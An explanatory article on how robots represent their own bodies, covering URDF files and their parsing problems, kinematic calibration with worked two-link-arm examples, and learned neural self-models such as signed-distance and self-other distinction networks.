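# Inspecting the learned self-models of robots

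## What is a robot's self-model, and what does it mean to inspect one?

A robot's self-model is whatever the robot uses to represent its own body: how its parts join, how long and heavy they are, where its cameras and other sensors sit, and how to convert a position measured from one part into a position measured from another. An industrial arm ships with a self-model that engineers wrote and stored in its controller. For about two decades, researchers have also built robots that learn such a model from their own movements and sensor readings. More recently, they have trained neural networks that turn camera images directly into robot actions. These networks may have no separate model of the body, only whatever they learned about it during training.

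Inspecting a self-model means finding out what it contains, whether the contents are correct, and whether they affect what the robot does. This is ordinary engineering work when the self-model is a short file of lengths and angles, but researchers are still working out how to inspect one that is a neural network.

### What a robot has to know about its body

A robot arm is a chain of rigid parts, called links, with a joint between each link and the next. Most joints turn about a single axis, like a human elbow. The self-model has to record which link follows which, where each joint's axis lies, and how far apart the axes are. It also needs each link's shape so the robot can avoid hitting the table or itself, and each link's mass so the robot can work out how much force a movement takes.

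A position is defined only relative to a coordinate frame, which is an origin and a set of axes fixed to the room, the robot's base, its hand or a camera. "30 cm forward" from a ceiling camera is a different place from "30 cm forward" from the hand. Converting between frames generally takes six numbers, three for the shift and three for the rotation. *Body models in humans, animals, and robots* (Hoffmann, 2020) describes the iCub, a humanoid the size of a small child, whose self-model is essentially a sequence of these conversions between frames in its torso, arms, head and eyes. A standard convention reduces the six numbers to four for each link (two lengths and two angles), and the iCub's engineers took most of them from its design drawings.

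Cameras need the same treatment. A camera's extrinsics are its position and orientation relative to another frame. An error of just 1 degree in the recorded orientation makes an object one metre from the camera appear about 17 mm from its true position.

All of these facts stay the same from one minute to the next, apart from wear and damage. Posture changes as the robot moves, so the robot tracks it through proprioception, its readings of its own state, such as joint angles and the opening of the gripper. Hoffmann calls the lasting facts the "body model" and the current posture the "body state". Forward kinematics combines the current joint positions with the stored lengths and axes to calculate the position and orientation of a body part, usually the end effector, which is the gripper or hand at the end of the arm.

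### A two-link arm, worked through

Take an arm that moves flat on a tabletop. Its first link is l1 = 0.40 m long and its second is l2 = 0.30 m. The angle q1 is the direction of the first link, measured at the base, and q2 is the bend at the elbow. The tip is then at

x = l1 cos q1 + l2 cos(q1 + q2)

y = l1 sin q1 + l2 sin(q1 + q2)

With q1 = 0 and the elbow at 90 degrees, the calculated tip position is x = 0.40 m and y = 0.30 m. The calculation uses link lengths from the self-model and joint angles from proprioception.

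A controller also needs to know how the tip will move, and for that it uses the Jacobian, the matrix that relates a small change in each joint to the resulting movement of the end effector. For this arm it has two rows, one for x and one for y, and a column for each joint:

| | Per radian at the first joint | Per radian at the elbow |
|---|---|---|
| Change in x | −l1 sin q1 − l2 sin(q1 + q2) | −l2 sin(q1 + q2) |
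| Change in y | l1 cos q1 + l2 cos(q1 + q2) | l2 cos(q1 + q2) |

In the pose above, turning the first joint by 0.01 radian (a little over half a degree) moves the tip −3 mm in x and +4 mm in y. The same turn at the elbow moves the tip −3 mm in x and does not move it in y. Controllers use this relationship in reverse to calculate the joint changes that will produce a desired tip movement, so a wrong length in the self-model causes errors in those joint changes as well as in the estimate of where the tip is.

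How much does a wrong number cost? That depends on which number it is, and often on the pose.

| Error in the model or the readings | Tip error, arm straight | Tip error, elbow at 90° |
|---|---|---|
| Second link recorded 10 mm too long | 10 mm | 10 mm |
| First joint angle off by 1° | 12 mm | 9 mm |
| Elbow angle off by 1° | 5 mm | 5 mm |
| First link 10 mm too long and second 10 mm too short | 0 mm | 14 mm |

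If the model makes the second link 10 mm too long, the predicted tip is 10 mm too far along that link's direction in every pose. An error at the first joint swings the whole predicted arm about its base, so its effect grows with the distance from base to tip, which is 0.70 m when the arm is straight and 0.50 m when the elbow is at a right angle. The model in the last row has two wrong lengths but predicts the tip perfectly when the arm is straight, so someone who tested only that pose would pass it.

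### Where a self-model can live

The oldest place to store a self-model is a file that engineers write by hand, today often in the Unified Robot Description Format (URDF), which lists a robot's links, joints, shapes and masses. Such a model is explicit, meaning that it represents joints, lengths and frames as named quantities, so a reader can tell which number describes the forearm. *Body Schema in Robotics* (Hoffmann, Marques and colleagues, 2010) uses the contrast between explicit and implicit models as the main axis of its review. An implicit self-model has no named quantities. Its information about the body is spread across a neural network's weights and activations, which are the numbers the network computes while processing an input.

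Equations hold for poses that nobody has tried, while Hoffmann expects an implicit model to give sensible answers only within the range of its examples. Similarly, *Body Schema Policy* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard neural networks trained to do forward kinematics struggled beyond the range of their training data.

A self-model can also be a separate model that the robot learns from its own data and a controller then uses. Such a model can contain explicit parameters. In *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, Chen and Tan (2026) supplied only the order in which the joints connect, and their method recovered numerical values for the axis of every joint, from which forward kinematics and the Jacobian can be calculated by formula. The humanoid in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) instead learned a function from joint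 angles to the region of space its body fills, which outputs a shape but no list of link lengths. Some learned models are deliberately partial. In *Know Your Body* (2026), a vision-language model controls a robot with the help of a body model it can query, which covers a few relations useful for action, such as how moving the hand shifts the picture from the wrist camera.

A self-model is hardest to inspect inside a policy, the learned function that turns observations into robot actions. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which start from a network trained on images and text and learn to output robot actions. Even if a VLA is never given the length of the robot's forearm, its actions have to account for that length at least roughly. Policies can also mix the types of self-model. Zhang and colleagues built a policy for a Unitree G1 humanoid in which they fixed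 which links connect to which, and training supplied everything else, including a set of internal joint motions. A person can read the connections off the design. The internal motions use the mathematics of real joint axes, but nothing forces them to match the robot's own axes.

One robot may have several self-models at once. A policy might output "move the hand 2 cm left", while a conventional controller uses its own hand-written model to calculate the joint movements. Both must use the same definition of "left". The survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes the general point that a policy's output gets its physical meaning from conventions about actions, so the same output can perform differently on robots with different bodies, sensors or controllers.

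### Three questions, often confused

Claims that a self-model is "interpretable" or "accurate" tend to run together three questions that need separate answers:

- Can a person read what is in the model?
- Can someone check it against the actual body?
- Does the robot act on it?

A file that gives the second link as 0.31 m is readable but wrong for the arm above, and finding the error requires measuring the arm. Chen and Tan produced a less obvious case with a simulated seven-joint arm. They compared two versions of their model that differed only in the joint axes, which were fitted to camera images in one version and to measured movements of the end effector in the other. Both versions list all their axes and render pictures of the arm of similar quality, but the version with axes from images misplaced the end effector by 34.19 mm on average, compared with 2.49 mm for the other.

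Checking a self-model does not require reading its weights, either. Suppose a network takes q1 and q2 and returns x and y for the tip of the two-link arm. Even if no single weight equals 0.30, anyone can put a marker on the tip, move the arm through a hundred poses and compare the measured positions with the network's predictions. A stricter comparison is a better test of the model. The humanoid above used its learned body shape to work out seven arm joint angles that would bring its hand to a small night-light on a table, so it did act on its self-model in that task. But the light could come on once the centre of the hand was within 100 mm of the target. Every error in the table for the two-link arm is several times smaller than that, so all of them would pass the same test.

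Inspecting a self-model also means checking whether the robot uses it. Suppose the two-link arm runs on a policy that goes straight from camera images to joint commands, and a correct file happens to sit on the same computer. A person could check every length in the file, but changing one from 0.30 to 0.35 would not alter the arm's movements. This experiment is easy with a file, because a person can edit the number and watch the arm. A network has no such number to edit, so researchers train probes (small models that read a chosen quantity out of the activations) and make activation edits, changing the activations while the network runs to see what the robot does.

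A good probe result doesn't show whether the policy uses the information the probe recovers. MolmoBot is a VLA whose image-processing part receives no joint readings. In *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a linear probe on that part still recovered the gripper's position with an R² of 0.92 (1 would be perfect) in simulated houses that were not in the probe's training data. The paper explicitly defines a quantity as readable whether or not the policy uses it.

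A policy can contain information that would improve an action and still get the action wrong. *ReRead* (2026) added a module to frozen policies to predict corrections to their actions. The module used only intermediate results that the policy had already computed, and received no images. On one task with a real two-armed robot, it raised the success rate from 0% to 36%. The information recovered in that task concerned the stage of the task rather than the geometry of the body, so the result is an analogy for self-models, not direct evidence about them. Still, it is a reason not to infer from a clumsy reach that the network lacks the arm's geometry.

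### The body schema, and where the analogy stops

The idea that an agent has a representation of its own body came into robotics from neurology. In 1911 Henry Head and Gordon Holmes proposed a postural schema, for awareness of the body's position in space, and a surface schema, for locating a touch on the skin. Later writers mostly distinguish the body schema from the body image. Hoffmann (2022), in *Body schema or the body as its own best model*, describes the schema as a system of sensory-motor capacities that works without awareness, and the image as a person's perceptions, attitudes and beliefs about their own body.

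Hoffmann and colleagues recount two cases from the neuroscientist Jacques Paillard that show why the distinction caught on. G.L. could report where someone had touched her and point to the spot on a drawing of a body, but could not point to it on her own body. R.S. could not feel the touch or say where it was, yet she moved her hand to the spot without error. In both patients, what they could report about the body differed from what guided their movements, much as what can be read from a robot's self-model can differ from what the robot uses.

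Roboticists adopted the term "self-model" for machines that acquire or correct a model of themselves. The survey *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots* (2020) lists methods ranging from chains of joints and links to neural networks. In one method, inspired by how often infants touch their own bodies, a humanoid corrects its model by reaching with one arm to touch points on the artificial skin of the other.

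The analogy between a robot's self-model and a biological body schema is loose, though. Hoffmann and colleagues put the engineer's kinematic model at the far end of their spectrum because it is fixed, precise and kept in one place, and because it is supplied from outside, using information that no animal can get about itself. A robot's recorded link length should also match the true length, whereas Hoffmann argues that successful action is the only criterion for an animal's representation of its body. Neuroscientists have not settled what a body schema is, and the term covers a range of observations more than any mechanism they have identified. A network with "body schema" in its name may resemble the biological kind in being learned and made for action, but an inspector cannot tell from this whether its contents are readable or correct.

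Some behaviour may need little self-model. The octopus has no known map of its body in its central nervous system. According to one hypothesis, it reaches by pointing the base of an arm at the target and sending a bend along the arm until the suckers touch something, which would not require it to know how long the arm is. So a successful reach, by itself, is weak evidence that a robot's network contains the length of its arm. Hoffmann would like robots to use their bodies this directly more often, but he acknowledges that a machine without a model is harder to understand and design, and that its makers can guarantee less about what it will do.

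## What can people check in a hand-written body model?

A URDF file describes the elbow of the two-link arm in fewer than twenty lines. The developers of the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source collection of robot software, introduced the format in 2009 so that many programs could share one description of a robot. A URDF is plain text in XML, which puts every value inside a named tag. The lines for the elbow give lengths in metres, angles in radians and masses in kilograms.

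```xml
<joint name="elbow" type="revolute">
  <parent link="upper_arm"/>
  <child link="forearm"/>
  <origin xyz="0.40 0 0" rpy="0 0 0"/>
  <axis xyz="0 0 1"/>
  <limit lower="-2.6" upper="2.6" effort="20" velocity="2.0"/>
</joint>
<link name="forearm">
  <inertial>
    <origin xyz="0.15 0 0"/>
    <mass value="0.5"/>
    <inertia ixx="0.0001" iyy="0.0038" izz="0.0038" ixy="0" ixz="0" iyz="0"/>
  </inertial>
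  <collision>
    <origin xyz="0.15 0 0" rpy="0 1.5708 0"/>
    <geometry><cylinder radius="0.02" length="0.30"/></geometry>
  </collision>
</link>
```

The parent is the link nearer the base, and the child is the link beyond the joint. "Revolute" means a hinge with end stops. The origin gives the joint's position (xyz) and rotation (rpy, for roll, pitch and yaw) in the parent's frame. Here, the elbow is 0.40 m along the upper arm. According to the ROS documentation, the child link's frame is the joint frame, so the forearm's frame starts at the elbow and turns with it.

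No entry is named "length of the upper arm". That length is the 0.40 in the elbow's origin, and the forearm's 0.30 m will appear in the origin of the joint at its far end. The 0.30 in the collision entry is a separate number, and correcting only that one would change where the robot expects to bump into things without moving the calculated tip.

The axis (0, 0, 1) points straight up from the table. ROS-Industrial, an open-source project that adapts ROS to manufacturing, lists the axis entry as optional, with (1, 0, 0) as the default. If an engineer deletes the line, the file is still valid, but the modelled forearm rolls about its long axis instead of swinging across the table.

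The limits give the hinge's range (2.6 radians is about 149 degrees), largest torque and highest speed. The inertial block holds the mass, the centre of mass and six numbers describing how strongly the link resists rotation about different axes. The collision shape is a cylinder that approximates the forearm, and a motion planner uses it to avoid obstacles. Most files also include a separate visual shape for drawing the robot on a screen, so the robot can look right even if its collision shape is wrong.

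### Tracing a camera measurement to the base

While the robot runs, its software keeps a tree of coordinate frames, with a frame for every link and sensor. The fixed parts of the tree, such as the position of a camera on its mount, come from the file. The latest joint readings supply the rotations at the joints. Each step from one frame to the next is a transform, a rotation followed by a shift. For the tabletop arm, software can store it as a matrix:

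T = [cos q, −sin q, x; sin q, cos q, y; 0, 0, 1]

Here q is the rotation, x and y are the shift, and semicolons separate the rows. In three dimensions the matrix is four by four. Multiplying matrices chains the steps together:

p_base = T_base←upper arm · T_upper arm←forearm · T_forearm←camera · p_camera

The iCub's chain of frames, as Hoffmann describes it, works the same way. Suppose the two-link arm has a camera 0.20 m along its forearm, looking towards the tip, and the camera locates a screw 0.15 m ahead and 0.02 m to the left. The first joint is at 0 and the elbow at 90 degrees. A reviewer can follow the screw down the chain:

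| Frame | Step | Screw at (x, y), in metres |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | The measurement itself | (0.15, 0.02) |
| Forearm | Shift by 0.20 along the forearm | (0.35, 0.02) |
| Upper arm | Turn by 90°, then shift by 0.40 | (0.38, 0.35) |
| Base | Turn by 0° | (0.38, 0.35) |

Every row gives a position that someone can check with a ruler. Suppose the mechanic mounted the camera upside down, but the file records it as upright. Left and right are then swapped, so the screw is really at (0.42, 0.35) and the answer in the last row is 40 mm off. Measuring along the forearm with a ruler already shows an error in the second row, which means the fault is in the camera's entry rather than in the joints.

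This exercise can go wrong in two ways. First, the reviewer may use the wrong frame for the measurement, since one physical camera can have several. *Extracting Semantics* gives the example of separate optical frames for different lenses. Second, the joint readings may not be from the same moment as the image. If the elbow turns at 1 radian per second and its reading is 50 milliseconds old, the calculated position of the screw, which is 0.35 m from the elbow, will be off by about 18 mm even though every number in the file is right.

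A tree has exactly one path between any two frames, so the calculation has exactly one answer. But a tree cannot contain a closed loop, so URDF cannot describe a mechanism whose links form one. *MineRobot* (2026), a modelling framework for underground mining machines, reports that URDF also does not natively encode linear actuators or redundant groups of actuators.

Two rivals to URDF can describe closed loops. The Simulation Description Format (SDF) also allows more types of joint than URDF, but *Extended URDF* (2025) criticizes it for leaving unclear how to divide a loop's inertia and where to place its constraints. MJCF, the format of the MuJoCo simulator, is designed to handle loops, but the same paper notes that it is closely tied to that simulator. URDF+ and Extended URDF are attempts to add loops to URDF itself.

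The meaning of the numbers also depends on the file format. According to its documentation, SDFormat gives a joint's pose relative to the child link, whereas URDF gives it relative to the parent. An engineer who copied "0.40 0 0" unchanged from URDF into SDFormat would put the elbow hinge 0.40 m along the forearm, 10 cm past its tip.

### What a reader can check at a desk

Many faults show up before anyone switches the robot on. These could all occur in the elbow's entry:

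| Check | Example of a fault |
|---|---|
| Syntax | A tag that nobody closed |
| Connectivity | A child called "fore_arm", when the link's name is "forearm" |
| Units | An upper limit of 149, in degrees; read as radians, that is almost 24 turns |
| Joint limits | A lower limit above the upper one |
| Inertia | An iyy of 0.038, with the decimal point one place off |

No solid object could have the values in the last fault. The moment of inertia about the x axis is the sum of mass times (y² + z²) over the whole body, and the moments about the other two axes follow the same pattern. So ixx + izz − iyy equals twice the sum of mass times y², which cannot be negative. The same reasoning applies to each axis, so no moment can exceed the sum of the other two. The forearm's original values pass this test, since 0.0038 is less than 0.0001 + 0.0038, but the mistyped one fails.

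Programs can do much of this work. *RFW-A* (2026), a collection of about 400,000 computer-generated articulated objects, applies a strict rule to every file. The file must have a single root, no cycles, and a path from the root to every link. Each joint needs a non-zero axis and consistent limits, each link needs a collision shape, and every shape file that the URDF references must exist and load. All of the collection's files passed, as did 99.87% and 97.15% of the files in two other collections. However, the rule doesn't test inertia, and it would accept an upper limit of 149 radians for an elbow, an error that a reader would need to know how far elbows bend to catch.

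Users have to work out a few facts that the file does not state. Klein-Seetharaman and Rakita (2025), in *Beyond URDF*, point out that a URDF does not give the number of independent joints. Users must count the joints, leaving out fixed joints and "mimic" joints, which copy another joint's motion. Their software generates files containing such derived facts, and its viewers draw the simplified collision shapes as well as the visual ones.

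None of these checks can tell whether the numbers fit a particular machine, which still takes measurements of the arm itself.

### One format, six readings

In *Understanding URDF*, Tola and Corke (2023) collected 322 URDF files, describing 195 different robots, from manufacturers, software packages and public code repositories. They ran each file through six parsers, the programs that read a URDF into memory, and counted a parser as successful if it returned any model, even with warnings.

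| Parser | Files loaded, of 322 |
|---|---|
| ROS parser (urdfdom) | 311 |
| MATLAB | 309 |
| Robotics Toolbox for Python | 306 |
| PyBullet | 252 |
| yourdfpy | 220 |
| urdfpy | 7 |

Only 11 files failed the official ROS parser, for faults such as a joint whose parent link did not exist, a repeated link name, or missing torque and speed limits. The much larger numbers of failures further down the table must come mostly from the parsers. For instance, PyBullet loaded none of the 16 files that came with the Drake toolbox, while the ROS parser loaded 14.

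*Enabling Digitalization in Modular Robotic Systems Integration* (Tola, 2023) traced some of the reasons for these loading failures. urdfpy could not follow shape-file paths that contained the word "package". MATLAB did not support mimic joints, which ROS had added in 2012, and Drake had published its own list of extensions and unsupported features. Tola and Corke suspect that thin documentation left developers to implement parts of the format from their own understanding. It would be worse if two programs loaded the same file but built different robot models from it, because this test could not detect the difference.

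The files also disagreed in another way. Of the 60 robots with files from more than one source, 11 had files that gave different forward kinematics, meaning that the same joint angles put the end of the robot in different places. Some of these differences may not be errors, since one file can end at the wrist and another at a gripper. The study compared the files without measuring any robots, so it cannot show which version was right. Readers often cannot ask the person who wrote the numbers either, since only 13 of the 322 files contained the word "author".

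Tola also tested check_urdf, the standard ROS tool for validating URDF files. The ROS documentation required a URDF to contain a joint, but check_urdf accepted a file Tola wrote without one and gave no error or warning. Passing the check therefore did not mean that a file met the written rules. It is debatable whether the tool or the documentation was at fault, because a single rigid block is a reasonable model. The current documentation of *urdfdom*, the library behind the official ROS parser, gives a one-link file with no joint as an example.

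### What has changed since 2023

In 2023 URDF had no version numbers, so a program could not declare which version of the format it supported. A participant in the developers' forum thread *Allow for more complex joints in URDF* said that even the specification's text was not under version control. According to Tola, the format's schema, which lets general XML tools check a URDF file's structure, had not been updated in ten years.

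ROS's *Changelog for package urdfdom* records improvements to the schema in June 2025. A release in November 2025 added quaternions, which represent a rotation with four numbers, and the next release, ten days later, removed them. They returned in February 2026 with support for URDF 1.1. The library's documentation now also describes version 1.2, which adds limits on acceleration, deceleration and jerk (how fast acceleration changes). The library treats any file without a version number as version 1.0.

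A reviewer now needs a file's version number to know what a missing entry means. If an engineer leaves out the elbow's torque limit, a 1.0 file fails to parse, but in a 1.2 file the parser sets the limit to infinity, so the elbow has no torque limit. If the engineer leaves out the lower and upper angles, the parser sets both to zero in a 1.0 file, which describes a hinge that cannot move, but rejects a 1.2 file. And if a 1.0 file gives a rotation as a quaternion, the library issues a warning and ignores it, which could leave the part facing the wrong way.

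These rules improve how files are read, but they don't check whether a file matches the actual robot. Some manufacturers are working on that. *Kilted to Lyrical*, a set of upgrade notes from Universal Robots, which makes a widely used family of arms, lists "automatic robot model verification at startup" among the changes to the company's ROS driver.

### Fitting the numbers to one machine

Calibration is the standard way to correct a model's numbers. An engineer moves the robot to several poses, measures where one part of it ends up each time, compares the measurements with the model's predictions, and calculates the corrections that best explain the differences.

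For the two-link arm, suppose the engineer puts a marker on the tip and tracks it with an external camera system. The unknowns are a, the correction to the first link's length, and b, the correction to the second. Two poses give three useful measurements:

| Pose and direction | Measured minus predicted | What should explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Arm straight, x | −0.7 mm | a + b |
| Elbow at 90°, x | +2.0 mm | a |
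| Elbow at 90°, y | −3.0 mm | b |

No a and b satisfy all three rows, because every measurement contains a little noise. The method of least squares picks the values that make the squared misfits as small as possible in total:

(a + b + 0.7)² + (a − 2.0)² + (b + 3.0)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2a + b = 1.3 and a + 2b = −3.7, so a = 2.1 mm and b = −2.9 mm. The engineer changes 0.40 to 0.4021 and 0.30 to 0.2971, which reduces the error in each row to 0.1 mm. The straight pose alone could have determined only the sum of the two lengths.

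The general recipe has the same form. Collect the differences in a vector e, and build a matrix J that resembles the arm's Jacobian but has a column for each number in the model instead of each joint. The corrections are then

Δ = (JᵀJ)⁻¹ Jᵀ e

Errors in angles enter through sines and cosines, so J is accurate only for small changes, and software repeats the calculation until the corrections become negligible. It is good practice to finish by testing the model on poses that were not used in the fit. A hand-written model calibrated this way is also a much stronger baseline for a learned model than one taken straight from the drawings.

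### Finding out where the camera sits

Cameras are awkward to measure with a ruler, because the point from which a camera "sees" is inside the lens housing. Hand-eye calibration gets round this by moving the camera. Suppose it sits on the hand of an arm with six joints, and call its unknown pose relative to the hand X. The engineer fixes a printed pattern to the table and photographs it from two hand poses. In the first, forward kinematics gives the hand's pose relative to the base, H1, and the image gives the pattern's pose relative to the camera, C1. The second provides H2 and C2. Since the pattern has stayed put, both chains have to end in the same place:

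H1 X C1 = H2 X C2

Multiply on the left by the inverse of H2 and on the right by the inverse of C1, and the equation becomes

(H2⁻¹ H1) X = X (C2 C1⁻¹), or AX = XB

A is the hand's movement calculated from the joints, and B is the camera's movement calculated from the images. X is the one mounting position that makes the two agree. Finding it takes at least two movements, in which the hand turns about axes that are not parallel. Both joint axes of the tabletop arm are vertical, so the camera's height relative to the hand cannot be found from this equation, however much data is recorded. In practice, engineers record many poses and again solve by least squares.

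The weak point is A, which comes from the arm's own model. If the last joint's reading is off by a constant angle, the equation can still balance perfectly, because an error in X cancels the joint error. The file then has wrong entries for both the joint and the camera.

### Calibrating by touch and sight

Trackers are expensive and tend to stay in the laboratory. *Learning Body Models* (Hoffmann, 2021) reviews methods that let a robot calibrate itself with its own sensors. They rely on redundancy, meaning that the robot can work out the same position in two ways. When the iCub touches its left forearm with its right hand, the chains of transforms through the two arms should meet at the point of contact. The least-squares calculation uses any gap between them instead of the tracker's measurements. In self-observation, the robot looks at its own hand and compares where the hand appears in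 the image with where the model predicts it will appear.

Hoffmann's group calibrated a simulated iCub using touch, sight and both together. Using both produced the best corrections and identified the individual parameters more reliably. A later experiment on a two-armed industrial robot also tested contact with a flat surface and measurement by an external device. Surprisingly, self-touch gave the best and most stable results of any single method, including the external device. Every combination did better than any single method, and the combined corrections were also more accurate in parts of the workspace that the calibration had not covered. The second experiment deserves more weight because it used a physical robot, whose body can flex in ways that a simulation leaves out unless someone programs them in.

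Joint angles and self-touch alone cannot reveal an error in the model's overall scale. If every length in the model were 1% too long, both calculated arms would grow in proportion and still meet at the point of contact. To detect the error, people need at least one length from a drawing or a ruler.

### What the numbers leave out

After calibration, the engineer of the two-link arm knows that the first link is 2.1 mm longer than the length in the model file, and can correct that number and see the predictions improve. People can find an error in a hand-written model, trace it to a particular entry and correct it without changing the rest, which is the main practical benefit of a readable model.

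Correcting a URDF still takes some care. Tola and Corke found that 95% of the files in their collection were generated with xacro, a macro language that assembles a URDF from templates. A correction typed into the generated file is lost the next time someone regenerates it. For a second paper, Tola and Corke (2023) surveyed 510 robot developers, and 65% of those who answered a question about improvements wanted better tools for validating URDFs.

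There are also errors that no entry can correct. ROS-Industrial states that the specification assumes rigid links and does not support flexible elements. A forearm that bends under a heavy load has no single correct origin for its gripper, and a calibration that mixes loaded and unloaded poses will produce a compromise that is wrong for both. The specification cannot describe soft fingers for the same reason, and it has no entry for a cable that pulls on the wrist in some poses and hangs slack in others.

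Wear can be harder to notice. Suppose the elbow's gears have loosened until the forearm can rock by half a degree, which moves the tip by 2.6 mm. If the engineer moves the arm into every calibration pose from the same side, the gears always settle the same way and the fit looks excellent. But the tip will be off by 2.6 mm whenever the arm arrives from the other direction.

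## What can people see in a body model held in a neural network?

A hand-written model can describe only the things its format has entries for. A network trained on measurements of one particular robot can learn things that such a format leaves out. For example, if a cable runs along the forearm during recording, the network can learn the cable as part of the arm's shape. But the network has no entries to read, so people have to find out what it has learned by feeding it inputs and looking at the outputs.

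### The distance from a point to the body

*Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network that models the body of a small robot arm. The network takes the arm's four joint angles and the coordinates of a point in space, and outputs the signed distance from that point to the nearest part of the arm's surface. The distance is positive outside the body, zero on its surface and negative inside it.

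Take the two-link arm again, with the first joint at 0 and both links 0.02 m in radius. A perfect model of this kind would give these values for three points level with the middle of the arm:

| Point (x, y), in metres | Elbow at 90° | Elbow at 0° |
|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.15) | −0.02 m (inside) | 0.13 m |
| (0.42, 0.15) | 0 m (on the surface) | 0.13 m |
| (0.55, 0) | 0.13 m | −0.02 m (inside) |

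The group collected training data with five depth cameras, four around the arm and one above it. A depth camera records the distance to each visible spot, so software could merge the five views into a cloud of points on the robot's surface. The arm moved to random poses, and the group recorded 7,888 pairs of joint angles and point clouds, each taking about eight seconds. The group did not give the network any link shapes, joint positions or axes.

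The cameras supply points on the surface but no distances for points elsewhere. The loss, which is the number that training tries to make as small as possible, therefore relies on general facts about signed distances. Writing f for the network's output, n for the direction pointing straight out of the surface and α for a constant, it adds up three penalties over many sampled points:

- everywhere: | |∇f| − 1 |
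- on the surface: |f| + (1 − ∇f · n)
- off the surface: exp(−α|f|)

∇f is the gradient, the direction and rate of f's steepest increase. The top line pushes f to change by one metre for every metre directly away from the body. The middle line pushes f to be zero on the surface and to increase outwards, and the bottom line penalizes values near zero anywhere else. The loss doesn't refer to links or joints, so it doesn't require the modelled forearm to keep the same length while the elbow bends.

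The paper reports that the model is accurate to about one percent of the workspace. For the two-link arm, whose workspace is 1.4 m across, that would be 14 mm, as much as the worst tip error that a wrong length or angle caused in the earlier examples. The group scored predictions for unseen poses with the Chamfer distance, which is the average distance from each point on one surface to the nearest point on the other. This is a sensible measure of overall shape, but an error in a single length can have very little effect on it. If a model made the two-link arm's forearm 10 mm too long, nearly all of the two surfaces would still coincide, and the average gap would be well under 1 mm.

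The network outperformed a simple lookup that returned the stored scan with the most similar joint angles, so it had learned something about how the shape changes between the poses in its training data.

### From queries to a picture

Hod Lipson, whose laboratory built the model, said in Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022), "You can't just peek into a neural network; it's a black box." His team tried several ways of visualizing the self-model before seeing what he called a "gently flickering cloud" that surrounded the robot's body and followed its movements.

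A person can draw the learned body by fixing the joint angles and querying the network at every point of a grid. The surface passes between any two neighbouring points whose values have opposite signs. If the points are 10 mm apart and their values are +3 mm and −7 mm, the surface is about 3 mm from the outer point. Software joins these crossings into a mesh of small triangles. At 10 mm spacing, a one-metre cube needs about a million queries. Chen and colleagues report that drawing the whole arm took about 2.4 seconds on one graphics card.

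The mesh can reveal a missing gripper, a link that is too thick or a forearm pointing the wrong way, but it doesn't mark the joint axes or the boundaries between links. To find the elbow's axis, a person could draw the arm twice, changing only the elbow angle, and work out which points stayed still. To measure the upper arm, they could find the shoulder's axis the same way and then measure the distance between the two axes. People would measure an unfamiliar robot in much the same way, but a real upper arm stays the same length, while the one in the network might measure 400 mm for one pair of poses and 404 mm for another.

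The occupancy output doesn't identify the hand either. To make the arm touch a ball with its end effector, the group had to add two layers to the part of the network that processes joint angles and train those layers on known end-effector positions. The test error was about 0.5 cm, compared with 1.3 cm for a network of the same design trained from scratch. The original training had evidently produced information that helps locate the hand, but people could not see that information in a drawing of the body.

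A planner can also query the model. In 100 simulated tasks with a block in the way, the planner produced 95 paths that were free of collisions according to the self-model. When the group ran them, 92 were collision-free. A drawing made from the same network would have been a poor safety check for the other three, since it would share any errors in the network.

### Tracing damage to a motor

The group also changed the physical arm in two ways to see whether the self-model could help diagnose the changes. In one test, they unplugged the data cable of the second-to-last motor, which left that joint stuck at 90 degrees. In the other, they attached a 3D-printed plastic stick to the end effector.

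The software detected a change fairly easily by comparing the learned body with a new scan. The mismatch was clearly larger than for the intact arm at the same joint angles.

To identify the change, the software then searched for the joint angles that best fit the learned body to the new scan. With the motor unplugged, the best angle for that joint stayed around 90 degrees whatever the command had been. With the stick attached, all the inferred angles stayed close to the commands, so the method identified a change in the body's structure, with the motors still working. The group then updated the network with further scans of the changed arm. The update needed about 50 examples, and retraining took 8 minutes on average. People could compare drawings from before and after the update to see whether the network had learned the new shape.

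This is probably the best evidence that such a model is useful, because it led to a diagnosis a mechanic could act on. But the method could identify the motor only because the network has a labelled input for each joint's angle. It has no input for the length of the forearm, so no search over the inputs could show that the forearm is bent. The method also diagnosed a changed structure by elimination, from two possibilities the researchers had listed. A shifted camera could leave the inferred angles close to the commanded ones and produce the same diagnosis. The researchers left cases with both kinds of damage at once for later work.

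### Learning from images with two bodies in them

Chen's group could assume that everything the cameras recorded inside the workspace was the robot. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* uses a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, filmed by one ordinary colour camera about two metres in front of it. A person or a second robot is also in view, so the software has to work out which body is the G1's before the G1 can learn its own shape.

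An existing segmentation program outlines the two bodies in each image, without naming them. One network converts the 29 joint angles and the robot's heading into a short list of numbers, and another converts each silhouette into a list of the same length. The dot product of the two lists gives a similarity s for each silhouette, and the software turns the similarities into weights:

w₁ = exp(s₁/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ))

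The weight w₂ has the same form. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favor the better match. With similarities of 0.80 and 0.79 and the study's τ of 0.003, the better match gets 97% of the weight. With a τ of 0.3, it would get 51%, so the two bodies would count almost equally. In the study's comparison, raising τ to 0.3 reduced accuracy from 99.69% to 68.84%.

Training needs no labels because one of the silhouettes in each image matches the joint readings recorded at the same moment, while silhouettes from other moments usually don't. The training objective rewards high similarity between joint readings and the weighted silhouettes from their own image, relative to those from other images. A bystander's movements don't follow the robot's joints, so putting weight on the bystander makes a good match harder to achieve. After training, the software chose the right silhouette in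 99.69% of unseen images with a person and 99.50% of simulated images with an identical robot, far above the general vision-language models in the same comparison.

The chosen silhouettes then serve as training data for an occupancy model. Its main output is a density, which is high where the body fills a point. To compare densities with a flat silhouette, the software follows a line of sight from the camera through each pixel and samples points along it. A point with density σ that stands for a stretch of length δ gets an opacity of

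a = 1 − exp(−σδ)

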